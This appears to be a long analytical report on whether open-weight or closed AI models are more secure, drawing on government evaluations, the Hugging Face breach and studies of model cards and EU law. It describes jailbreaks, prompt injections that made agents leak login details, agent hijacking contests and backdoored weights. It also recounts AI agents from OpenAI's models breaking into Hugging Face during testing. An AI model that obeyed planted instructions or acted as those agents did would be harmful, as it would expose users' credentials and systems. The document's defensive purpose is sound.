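Whether open or closed models are more secure depends on whose security is at stake, because releasing a model's weights can make some people safer and others less safe. A hospital that uses the model wants its patients' notes to stay private and its assistant to give correct answers whenever doctors need it. The model's developer wants to protect an expensive asset and be able to correct mistakes. Members of the public, who may never use the model, are safer if criminals can't get much help from it.

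The better choice for the hospital depends mostly on whether it has the staff to run a model well. A developer keeps more control with a closed model, although the weights are then worth stealing. If a model can do serious damage, the public is safer if it is closed, because nobody can undo an open release. The arguments for these conclusions vary considerably in strength.

The usual security case for open weights is that:

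- outsiders can inspect the model;
- the user's data stays on the user's own machines;
- the version the user tested does not change;
- no provider can cut off access.

### Inspection and the "many eyes" argument

Programmers have long argued that open-source software is safer because many people can look for its mistakes. The programmer Eric Raymond summed this up in the 1990s as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". This works only if people look. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in a library that much of the web used for encryption, was in public code for two years before anyone reported it in 2014. Once someone had found it, any programmer could see in the code that the program sent back as many bytes as a visitor claimed to have sent, without checking the claim. The flaw could then be fixed with a few lines of code.

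The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, made a similar argument about AI in 2024. *Public Safety*, a chapter of its report on open-weight models, says that publishing weights lets more people look for vulnerabilities and develop fixes. This is true, but examining weights is very different from reading code.

| Step | With source code | With weights |
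|---|---|---|
| Noticing a flaw | Read the code or run the program | Run the model, since nobody can read the weights |
| Finding the cause | Trace it to particular lines | Guess from the model's internal signals and test the guess |
| Repairing it | Change those lines | Usually train the model further, which can change other behaviour |
| Checking the repair | Read the change and rerun the tests | Rerun the tests |
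| Passing it on | Users install the update | Makers of derivatives have to repeat their own training |

If a hospital's AI assistant recommends a wrong dose, an engineer who has all its weights still can't identify which ones caused the error. Tools that scan weights for backdoors find some but miss others. The argument that open models are more secure because anyone can inspect them does fully apply to the readable files in a repository, such as the chat template and any Python code.

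Whether a model is open or closed also affects how outsiders can test it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers. According to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI did not use Z.ai's service. Z.ai therefore could not see the questions or treat them differently from ordinary traffic. To measure the full abilities of closed American models, CAISI needed versions with the providers' filters switched off, which the public can't get.

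Some tests need a model's weights, and outsiders who want to test a closed model in any depth depend on its developer for access. NTIA goes further and calls access to weights necessary for most useful testing, though not enough for the most thorough kind. "Necessary" seems too strong, because CAISI learned a lot about closed models by sending them questions.

The hospital's adapted copy is also likely to get far less scrutiny than Llama itself. With the weights, the hospital could commission a test, but it would have to pay for one.

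### Keeping data on the user's machines

An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware doesn't have to send its text to anyone. This is probably the strongest of the four claims. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford suggests that doubters run the weights from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and monitor the network to confirm that no data leaves the machine.

However, this doesn't help people who rent a copy from a hosting company or use DeepSeek's own service, which Hartford notes sends text to servers in China. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, Airbnb said it runs its few Chinese models only through approved American hosting companies.

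OpenRouter is an American service that passes requests on to many different models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. All of those requests went through at least one outside company, OpenRouter itself. Its records don't cover privately run copies of models, so they can't be used to measure what share of all users keep their data on their own systems.

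An agent built on a model can send data out, even though the weights alone cannot. In September 2025, CAISI tested agents based on DeepSeek's models in a simulated environment, where attackers planted malicious instructions in the material the agents read. Some agents followed the instructions and sent out users' login details. Hartford's network test would not reveal this problem unless the model had tools and somebody gave it a malicious document. If the hospital gives a local model access to email or the web, the hospital still has to restrict where the model can send data.

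### Fixed versions and continued access

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists benefits of open weights including private hosting, research that needs access to the weights, and a stable base that providers cannot change or retire. A hospital with its own copy of a model can rely on last year's test results as long as the files, settings and software are the same.

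The benefit is smaller for someone who uses an open-weight model through a hosting service, because the host can change its copy. Several versions may also share one name. CAISI tested an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its users, and warned that results could differ on Z.ai's service or other hosts.

A fixed version also keeps its faults. If somebody publishes a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards, the prompt will keep working on the hospital's copy until the hospital changes something, whereas the provider of a closed model might block it the same day. A fixed version makes behaviour more predictable, but whether it makes the hospital safer depends on how quickly the hospital responds to new attacks.

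A copy already on the hospital's disk would be hard to take away, but the hospital may not be able to download the next version. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes draft Chinese rules that could require approval before companies transfer some advanced models abroad. The technical thresholds include 10²⁶ calculations in training, two trillion weights, or a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. China's commerce ministry said that the rules would not affect access through APIs and websites. Foreign customers could then be able to rent a Chinese model but not download it, while open weights are supposed to protect them from the opposite risk, losing access to a rented model.

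The consultation on the draft ran until 15 November 2026. An organisation that needs future improvements should check that more than one developer publishes models it could use.

### Attacks on models with secret weights

Proponents of closed models argue that they are more secure because attackers do not have the weights, the provider can monitor use and repair or withdraw the model, and others can hold the provider to account.

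Without the weights, an attacker cannot retrain a model to remove its safeguards or calculate the most damaging change to an input. Keeping the weights secret therefore protects the model's users and the public. But an attacker can develop a prompt on an open model and try it on a closed one. NTIA cites a jailbreak developed on Meta's Llama 2 that also worked on GPT-4 and Claude. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text and from similar examples of refusal, which may be why they share some weaknesses.

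That example involves old models, and a single success doesn't show how often attacks transfer. Published attacks don't work on every model. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 against 31 public attacks designed to make an agent obey instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries or documents, and none of them worked in the final test. Public jailbreaks often made the model's answers to harmful requests less detailed, perhaps by confusing it.

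Attackers can also succeed without access to a model's weights. CAISI, AISI and the security company Gray Swan ran a competition in which people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents. All 13 of the leading models in the competition were hijacked at least once. If the attempts were spread evenly, each model faced about 19,000, so a single failure is weak evidence of the danger from an ordinary attacker. But an attacker who can try thousands of times for free needs only one success. Keeping weights secret makes attacks harder, and providers need other defences as well.

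### Monitoring, repair and accountability

AISI lists monitoring, filters and banning users among the measures that require control over access. A closed provider's filters seem to obstruct attackers, because CAISI switched them off when it measured what closed models could do, so that refusals would not lower the scores.

How much monitoring closed models protects the public depends on what else attackers can use. If a free open-weight model is just as good at finding software flaws, a criminal blocked by one company can use that model instead. Monitoring is therefore most valuable when closed models are much more capable than open ones. It also reduces users' privacy, because a provider looking for misuse has to examine its customers' text, including that of honest customers.

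The provider of a closed model can repair or withdraw it for everyone, as OpenAI did when it reversed its GPT-4o update. This helps only if the provider notices the problem and chooses to act. Users also have no say in the decision, as when customers lost access to Claude Fable 5.

The claim about accountability is the weakest of the four. Closed providers are named companies that sign contracts, but so are most developers of leading open models. Z.ai, for example, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. A free licence usually disclaims liability, so a customer with a paid contract is better placed to take legal action. The difference in accountability is larger for derivatives, because anyone with an anonymous account can publish one.

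Governments also find it easier to test a closed model before release, since its developer decides when anyone gets access. In August 2026 the White House showed leading American AI companies a framework for such tests. According to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a summary of American press reports by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, the framework is voluntary and covers only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities. People familiar with it said a breakthrough could bring in American open-weight models later. Excluding them seems backwards from the public's point of view, because a test before release is most useful when nobody can withdraw the model afterwards.

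Outsiders also depend on a closed developer for information when something goes wrong. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted Hugging Face's long report with the seven points OpenAI had published. OpenAI (2026) had promised a technical report and was working with METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, on an outside assessment. The reports came out on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack.

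### What the DeepSeek evaluation compared

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation is the best-known comparison, and people often cite it as evidence about open models in general. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on that DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's planted instructions as those based on the American models.

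A ratio of 12 is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since it could mean 12% against 1% or 96% against 8%. The jailbreak result is clearer, and the gap is too large for chance or small differences in the set-up to explain.

Hartford objects that CAISI conflated the risks of using DeepSeek's app with those of running the weights on a user's own machine. The criticism is fair for the public announcement, in which the US Commerce Secretary called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", but it doesn't undermine the jailbreak result. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the weights itself, so it tested the model and not DeepSeek's servers.

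Hartford's complaint about the choice of models is more serious. CAISI left out Llama, Mistral and Falcon, so its results cannot separate the effect of open weights from that of DeepSeek's modest spending on safety training. Hartford overstates the problem when he says CAISI included no other open models, because it included gpt-oss. If the 8% average for American models includes gpt-oss, that average suggests that an open-weight model can resist at least this jailbreak. Hartford says gpt-oss is very easy to jailbreak, but gives no figures.

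Hartford also objects that nobody can reproduce CAISI's private benchmarks. That is a drawback, but if the questions were public, developers could train on them and get misleadingly high scores. Hartford publishes uncensored models, so he has a stake in the argument, and the Commerce Department has a stake in promoting American products. He is right that CAISI reported no evidence of backdoors in DeepSeek's weights, though its published findings don't describe a search for them.

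### Later evaluations and the open-weight lag

CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro answered some of these objections. CAISI chose the benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. It estimated that the model was about eight months behind American models, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months.

CAISI combines the benchmarks into one score by treating the models like students taking an exam. If a model has ability *θ* and a question has difficulty *δ*, the model's chance of answering correctly is

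*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*δ* − *θ*)).

CAISI estimates the model abilities and question difficulties that best fit all the results, and reports them on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a question where DeepSeek had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. But a single score hides differences between fields. The two models were nearly equal on one mathematics test (97% and 100%) and far apart on a set of security puzzles (32% and 71%).

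CAISI's July evaluation of GLM-5.2 included two tests of hacking skill. In ExploitBench, a model must turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. CTF-Archive is a set of security puzzles.

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | No result | About 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | 48.4% |
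| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | 65.6% |

The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even with the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which involved building an attack step by step with no stated malicious purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. When CAISI used software to search for new ways of hijacking each agent, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. That comparison covered only one task and one route of attack.

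In its tests of safeguards and hijacking, CAISI left the closed models' filters on and added none to the open models. This is a sensible way to compare what users get by default, but it is less informative about how secure an open model would be for a careful organisation, which could add its own filter. The results also understate the danger from criminals, because CAISI did not test versions with the refusal training removed. CAISI describes its misuse results as a lower bound.

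AISI's July study estimates how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed models that an open model matches and counting the months between their releases. AISI gave the models 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, and longer exercises in which they attacked simulated company networks. On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a 32-step network exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

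The longer exercises are weaker evidence, because there were fewer of them and the networks had no active defenders. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it did not tune its set-up for them. The results apply only to security tasks, though AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar gap of four to eight months for AI in general, based on other organisations' data.

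Open models were also much cheaper. One long run of a network exercise cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus.

For the public, the lag is the time defenders have to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reads the shrinking lag as a sign that the balance between attackers and defenders is about to change. He co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but AISI similarly concluded that there is little time to prepare. Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, so if the lag held, an open-weight model with similar skills would appear between August and November. AISI warns against this kind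 of prediction because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance.

The next major open model, Kimi K3, did not catch up with the best American models. Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, launched it on 16 July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On ExploitBench, it did not run its own code on the target in any of the 41 tasks, whereas the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

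However, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The evaluators concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself if someone directed it and gave it a way in. According to TechInformed, Moonshot then published the weights, so an attacker can now run the model as often as they like. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of success, ten attempts would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The true success rate per attempt could be much higher or lower, since ten attempts are too few to measure it well.

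### From monitoring to concern about Chinese models

NTIA (2024) found too little evidence either to justify restricting open-weight models or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the US government monitor open-weight models without restricting those then available. It also proposed collecting evidence, setting thresholds that would signal a need to change policy, and keeping the option of restrictions.

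NTIA based its argument on marginal risk, the extra danger that an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. A model that writes phishing emails adds little risk if criminals already have several that do. This framing is sound, but the answer changes as models improve. In 2024, NTIA described the added risk of cyberattacks as unclear. Two years later, government evaluators found that Kimi K3 could complete a simulated attack on a company. They had designed the simulation to be winnable, but the model still did far more than a search engine can.

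CAISI's evaluations provide some of the monitoring that NTIA asked for. The political debate has moved from whether anyone should publish powerful weights to whether Americans should use Chinese models. A congressional report in November 2026 warned that American companies were becoming dependent on Chinese open-weight models, which can cost as little as one-thirtieth as much per token as American models. One of its main recommendations was to support American alternatives. At the time, the administration was also considering requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, but it had not restricted the models.

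An August 2026 article in Just Security argued for testing and restricting Chinese models, though it acknowledged that users can inspect open weights and run them entirely on American hardware. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if governments apply them at the right points, because developers lose control of a model once they publish it. Support for American open models has not become a clear priority. In August, Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, noted that the White House had left open-weight AI off its list of 15 critical technologies.

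Knowing a model's country of origin is a poor substitute for testing it. Uren finds the congressional report vague about the security risks because it mainly warns of problems that ordinary evaluations might miss, which could affect a model from any country. He thinks economic dependence is the bigger concern. According to the report, the delivery company DoorDash checks model files with hashes, allows only safe file formats and treats the model's outputs as untrusted, precautions that make just as much sense for an American model.

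### The Hugging Face breach and GLM-5.2

In July 2026, Hugging Face discovered that an attacker had broken into part of its systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacker first used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in the company's data-processing software and run code on one of its machines. The attacker then collected passwords and keys and moved into other systems over a weekend. AI agents carried out the whole operation, in many thousands of separate actions.

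To work out what had happened, Hugging Face wanted other AI agents to read the attackers' log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading closed models through their providers' services. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies these models as Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face said these filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

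The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and used it to reconstruct the order of events, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the days such work usually takes. Because the model ran locally, the attackers' data and the passwords it referred to never left the company's systems.

This is good evidence for two of the claims about open weights, since no provider could block the investigation and sensitive data stayed in-house. It is not evidence that GLM-5.2 was better at the work than Claude, because the filters prevented a comparison. Nobody outside Hugging Face has published a check of the analysis. The company makes money from open models, so it has an interest in the story, although it said that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

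A closed provider could also solve part of the problem by relaxing its filters for approved security teams. The hospital would have to get approved before an attack, and it would still be sending its logs to another company.

The case is less encouraging for the public. GLM-5.2 was useful because it would work with attack code, but it would do the same for a criminal. The model had refused none of CAISI's ten exploit-building tasks. An open-weight model is no better than a closed provider's filter at distinguishing defenders from attackers, and it errs by helping both.

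Hugging Face did not know at first which model had powered the attack. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own closed models had carried it out while the company was testing them. Keeping a model's weights closed therefore does not protect the public from mistakes the developer makes with it.

The breach also showed that an intruder who could alter files on Hugging Face might reach thousands of organisations that download models from it. The company found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, and Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported the same. Users who had pinned their models and kept separate records of the hashes could have checked this themselves.

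Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test a model that they can run themselves before they need it. This is sensible even for a hospital that uses a closed model for everyday work. The hospital may not own hardware that can run GLM-5.2, so it should test in advance whether a smaller model can read its logs well enough, and keep a copy of that model on a machine that an intruder in its main network cannot reach.

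## What model cards and system cards disclose

An organisation choosing a model usually starts with what the developer has written about it. This is normally a model card for an open model, and often a longer document called a system card for a leading closed model. Developers largely decide what to include in these documents.

### The original model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card to expose uneven performance. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. An overall score can hide such differences between groups. A system that is right 98% of the time for 90% of its users and 70% of the time for the other 10% is still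 about 95% accurate overall.

A model card reports results separately for each group, and for combinations such as age and sex. It was meant to have nine sections and fill one or two pages.

| Section | What the developer records | Use to someone checking security |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type, licence, contact address | Shows which version a known flaw affects and whom to tell about a new one |
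| Intended use | Planned uses and users, and uses to avoid | Shows whether the developer planned for the reader's use |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and conditions that may affect performance | Little |
| Metrics | How the developer measured performance, and why | Helps the reader interpret error rates |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets and the reasons for choosing them | May show whether the tests included difficult inputs |
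| Training data | The same details, where the developer can share them | May name sources that an attacker could have poisoned |
| Quantitative analyses | Results by group and combination of groups | Reveals uneven errors, but not planted ones |
| Ethical considerations | Risks, possible harms and steps taken against them | The most natural place for security information |
| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in testing and advice to users | May admit that nobody tested something |

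None of the nine sections is about security. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) finds the same gap in other documentation standards and proposes adding a security section. It cites a study in which almost two-thirds of the practitioners interviewed rated security as important, yet 24% had not heard of any of the common attacks the researchers mentioned. Some developers may therefore omit security because they do not know what to report.

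Reporting results by group does not help much against an attacker. It reveals faults only in the groups the tester chose to compare, so it would normally miss a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, and they also recommended outside audits and adversarial testing. One of their examples shows how quickly a card can go out of date. The first version of a tool for detecting abusive comments performed poorly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better, so a card for either version would have misled users of the other.

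### Hugging Face's version and system cards

On Hugging Face, the model card is the README file in the model's repository. It contains machine-readable metadata and free text for people. The metadata can include the licence, training datasets, base model and test results. A publisher can also name a newer version of the model in the metadata, and Hugging Face then shows a link to it on the model's page. This could direct users to a corrected version, but only if the publisher fills in the field and somebody looks at the page.

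The documented metadata has no field for security tests, known vulnerabilities or file hashes, so a program cannot use it to list models that have been scanned for backdoors. The base-model field does not cover a model trained on another model's answers.

Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* states that model cards are optional and that publishers can leave out sections, though it encourages them to complete as many as they can.

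A system card describes more than the model, because the developer of a closed model usually sells a service that also includes filters and hidden instructions. The card covers how these parts work together and what happened when people tried to misuse them. System cards are also much longer than model cards. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, published in May 2025, has more than 100 pages. Because customers of closed models cannot examine the model files themselves, they depend on these documents more than users of open models do.

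### How publishers fill in their cards

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), the largest early study of model cards on Hugging Face, found that 32,111 of the site's 74,970 models, or about 43%, had cards in October 2022. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

About 74% of the cards had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% one on evaluation, the two sections most likely to contain security information. The cards of the 100 most downloaded models covered these topics more often, with 39% covering limitations and 47% covering evaluation. They were also longer, averaging 521 words compared with 191 for all cards.

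The researchers also had a Hugging Face employee write detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes. Weekly downloads of these models then rose moderately compared with those of 92 similar models whose cards the researchers did not change. A long card is not evidence of careful testing, since someone who did not build the model can write one in less than an hour.

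By 2026, almost every popular model had a card. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They found that:

- 498 models (99.6%) had a model card;
- 425 (85.0%) had an explicit licence;
- 376 (75.2%) had what the study calls safety-specific fields;
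- 106 (21.2%) had an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses.

Many of the safety sections included a warning that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining what the developer had tested or which attacks had worked. That warning is probably true of every language model, so it does not help a hospital choose between two of them. Cards also rarely stated whether a model had been trained on another model's answers. Without that information, a user cannot tell where the model's refusal behavior came from or which other model's faults it may have picked up.

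The low count of use policies excludes Alibaba's policy for its Qwen models, because the models' cards and licences do not mention it. That policy may also be hard to enforce. Alibaba releases most Qwen models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which Chae and colleagues argue does not allow for a separate list of prohibitions. Honest users still need to read a use policy, even though it would not stop a criminal. The licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion, for example, restricts some medical uses.

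### What keyword counts can show

Chae and colleagues measured the safety content of cards by searching for words from twelve categories of risk, based on a list by the US standards agency NIST. Information security was the most common category, with at least one matching word in the cards of 288 models. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks were second, with 256 models.

These counts probably overstate how many cards discuss security. The information-security list includes "capabilities", "availability" and "integrity", and the list for chemical and biological risks includes any word beginning with "capabilit". A card that mentions a model's "improved reasoning capabilities" would therefore count in both categories, as would a card that states that nobody had tested the model's dangerous capabilities. The figure of 376 models with safety-specific fields seems to rest on the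 same kind of search, so it is not a reliable count of models with safety test results.

The search could also miss useful information, because the list does not include "jailbreak", "backdoor", "poisoning" or "prompt injection". A developer could report the results of 500 jailbreak attempts in one sentence and score zero. A keyword count is better at showing that a card does not discuss a subject than at showing how good a discussion is. Liang and colleagues also used keywords to detect sections, so their figures have a similar weakness.

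Keyword counts are more useful for comparing publishers, provided that the errors affect all of them about equally. Chae and colleagues, who studied only the top 500 models, found many of the keywords in cards from Meta and Google but few in cards for Qwen models. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of keywords. Liang and colleagues had found fuller cards among the most popular models, but they compared the top 100 with every card on the site, most of them for models that hardly anyone used. Both results can be true, because a popular model is more likely to have a reasonable card than an obscure one, but among popular models the number of downloads hardly predicts how much the developer has disclosed.

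### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Having people read what companies publish is a more careful way to judge disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their main models. Two researchers scored each answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The index counts information published anywhere, so a company can earn a point for something its model card leaves out.

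The average score was 40.69, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each. The 2024 average was 58, but the fall is hard to interpret because 55 of the 100 questions were new, only nine were unchanged, and several had become stricter. Some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for instance, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

These are the results that bear most directly on security:

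| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Measures to prevent theft of the weights | 8 |
| Outside parties it hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, published when the model came out | 4 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards worked | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its risk tests | 1 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its safeguard tests | 0 |
| How much of its test data was also in its training data | 0 |

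By comparison, 12 of the 13 companies published capability tests of their models. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability scores attract customers, while reports of risks could be used against the company in court. The last row of the table matters for both kinds of test because training on the test questions can inflate the score.

Some companies worry that describing their security helps attackers. Wan and colleagues think a company can answer the question about theft with little or no loss of security, and note that Anthropic and Google answered it even though both had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies that promised the Biden administration to protect their weights had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. The index prompted some of the newer disclosures.

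A high score means that a company is open about its model, not that the model is secure. Companies earn points for publishing test results, even terrible ones, but get no credit for excellent work they keep private. Scores also reflect effort, because companies could respond to their first scores, and their responses raised the scores by nearly ten points on average.

### A closed model and an open-weight model compared

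The index allows a fair comparison of Anthropic's closed model, Claude 4, with Alibaba's open-weight model, Qwen 3. Neither company submitted a report, so the researchers collected information on both in the same way.

| Subject | Points available | Claude 4 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks and risk testing | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Safeguards and protection of the weights | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Monitoring and reporting of problems after release | 7 | 4 | 0 |
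| Advice and tools for safe use by others | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Design of the model and the models it depends on | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Size, content and availability of the training data | 5 | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic published much more about testing and safeguards, while Alibaba published more about how it built the model. Part of this difference comes from the form of release, since protecting weights from theft matters little once a company has published them. An open-weight developer can still test for risks and tell people how to report a flaw. A hospital using Qwen could run the missing tests itself, but a customer of Anthropic cannot work out the missing details of Claude's design.

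Open developers can also report tests in detail. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, from August 2025, makes a useful comparison with Anthropic's system card for Claude 4:

- Anthropic tested Claude for jailbreaks, for obedience to malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, and for help with biological weapons. OpenAI's tests covered similar ground.
- Each company ran most of the tests itself. The British and American government institutes also tested Claude before its release, as did Apollo Research, a company that looks for deceptive behaviour in models. Outside experts reviewed OpenAI's method for its most important test.
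- Anthropic reported some results with its extra protections switched on and off. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker could, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk.
- Both companies described their training data only in general terms, so a reader cannot check the sources for poisoning.

OpenAI's fine-tuning test is the most relevant to the public, because criminals can remove the safeguards from any open-weight model. A hospital is more concerned with how the version it will install responds to jailbreaks and hidden instructions, but neither company could test the hospital's own adapted copy.

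IBM's open-weight Granite 3.3 got the highest score in the index, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are much more widely used, averaged about 30. Which company makes a model therefore seems to matter more than whether the model is open or closed, as Chae and colleagues also found in the cards.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turned some of this documentation into a legal duty. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, began to apply on 2 August 2025. Article 53 requires the provider of such a model to:

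- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to regulators on request;
- give companies that build the model into their own systems the information they need to understand its abilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Only the summary has to be public. A supplier that builds an assistant on a general-purpose model can ask for the information in the second item, but a hospital that buys the finished assistant has no such right under this article.

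Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its transparency chapter contains a Model Documentation Form, which Chae and colleagues say is meant to work like a model card. The form indicates which items go to regulators and which go to companies that build on the model. It mainly covers how the provider made and distributes the model. A separate chapter covers security testing and applies only to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones.

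Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, but not from those on copyright and the training summary. To qualify, a developer has to use a free and open-source licence and publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use. Chae and colleagues note that a model card can often provide this information. A developer can thus publish a fairly basic card and avoid preparing more detailed documents for regulators and customers.

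The exemption depends partly on the model's licence. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a licence does not qualify if it bars commercial use or restricts companies with many users. Meta's Llama licences require very large companies to get separate permission, so those models would probably not qualify, even though their weights are public.

The other limit is systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses it if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the developer then has to meet all the documentation duties however open the model is. It must also test the model against attacks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft and tampering. A common estimate of the calculations needed is

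6 × number of weights × number of training tokens.

Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations by this estimate, a little below the threshold. Training one with 405 billion weights on the same data takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵, well above it.

California sets a higher threshold. Since 1 January 2026, state law has required developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn over $500 million a year. Chae and colleagues say the law leaves out most open-weight models.

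### When a fine-tuner takes on duties

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original. The new provider has to document only what it changed. If the modifier does not know the original figure, the guidelines give fixed thresholds to use instead. The Commission can revise its guidelines and the Act's threshold for systemic risk, so a developer close to either limit should check the current texts.

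Few fine-tuners use close to a third of the computing that trained the original model. The Meditron team trained its 70-billion-weight model on about 48 billion tokens, while Meta trained the original, Llama 2, on about 2 trillion. Because the two models are the same size, the medical training took roughly 2.4% as much computing. If the hospital's supplier then trained its adapter on 10,000 discharge letters of 1,000 tokens each, each pass through the data covered 10 million tokens, or 0.0005% of Meta's total. Quantizing the result requires little or no training.

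None of the parties that changed the hospital's model after Meta released it would therefore have to provide documentation under Article 53. Other EU rules may still apply to the finished assistant, for example if it counts as a medical device. The computing power used for a modification may be a reasonable sign of how much it adds to a model's abilities, but it is a poor guide to how it affects security. ProjectDiscovery's password-stealing backdoor and the seemingly harmless fine-tuning that weakened safeguards in other experiments both took very little computing power. If the hospital wants a record of such changes, it will have to require one in its contract with the supplier.

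## What a model card should carry for security

A hospital that wants its supplier to document a model properly has to specify what the document should contain. Each field takes time for the supplier to fill in and for the hospital to read, so a field is worth including only if some possible answer would change what the hospital does.

### Four decisions

Someone who downloads a model has to decide whether to load it, what data and tools to connect it to, whether to build on it, and what to do when somebody finds a flaw.

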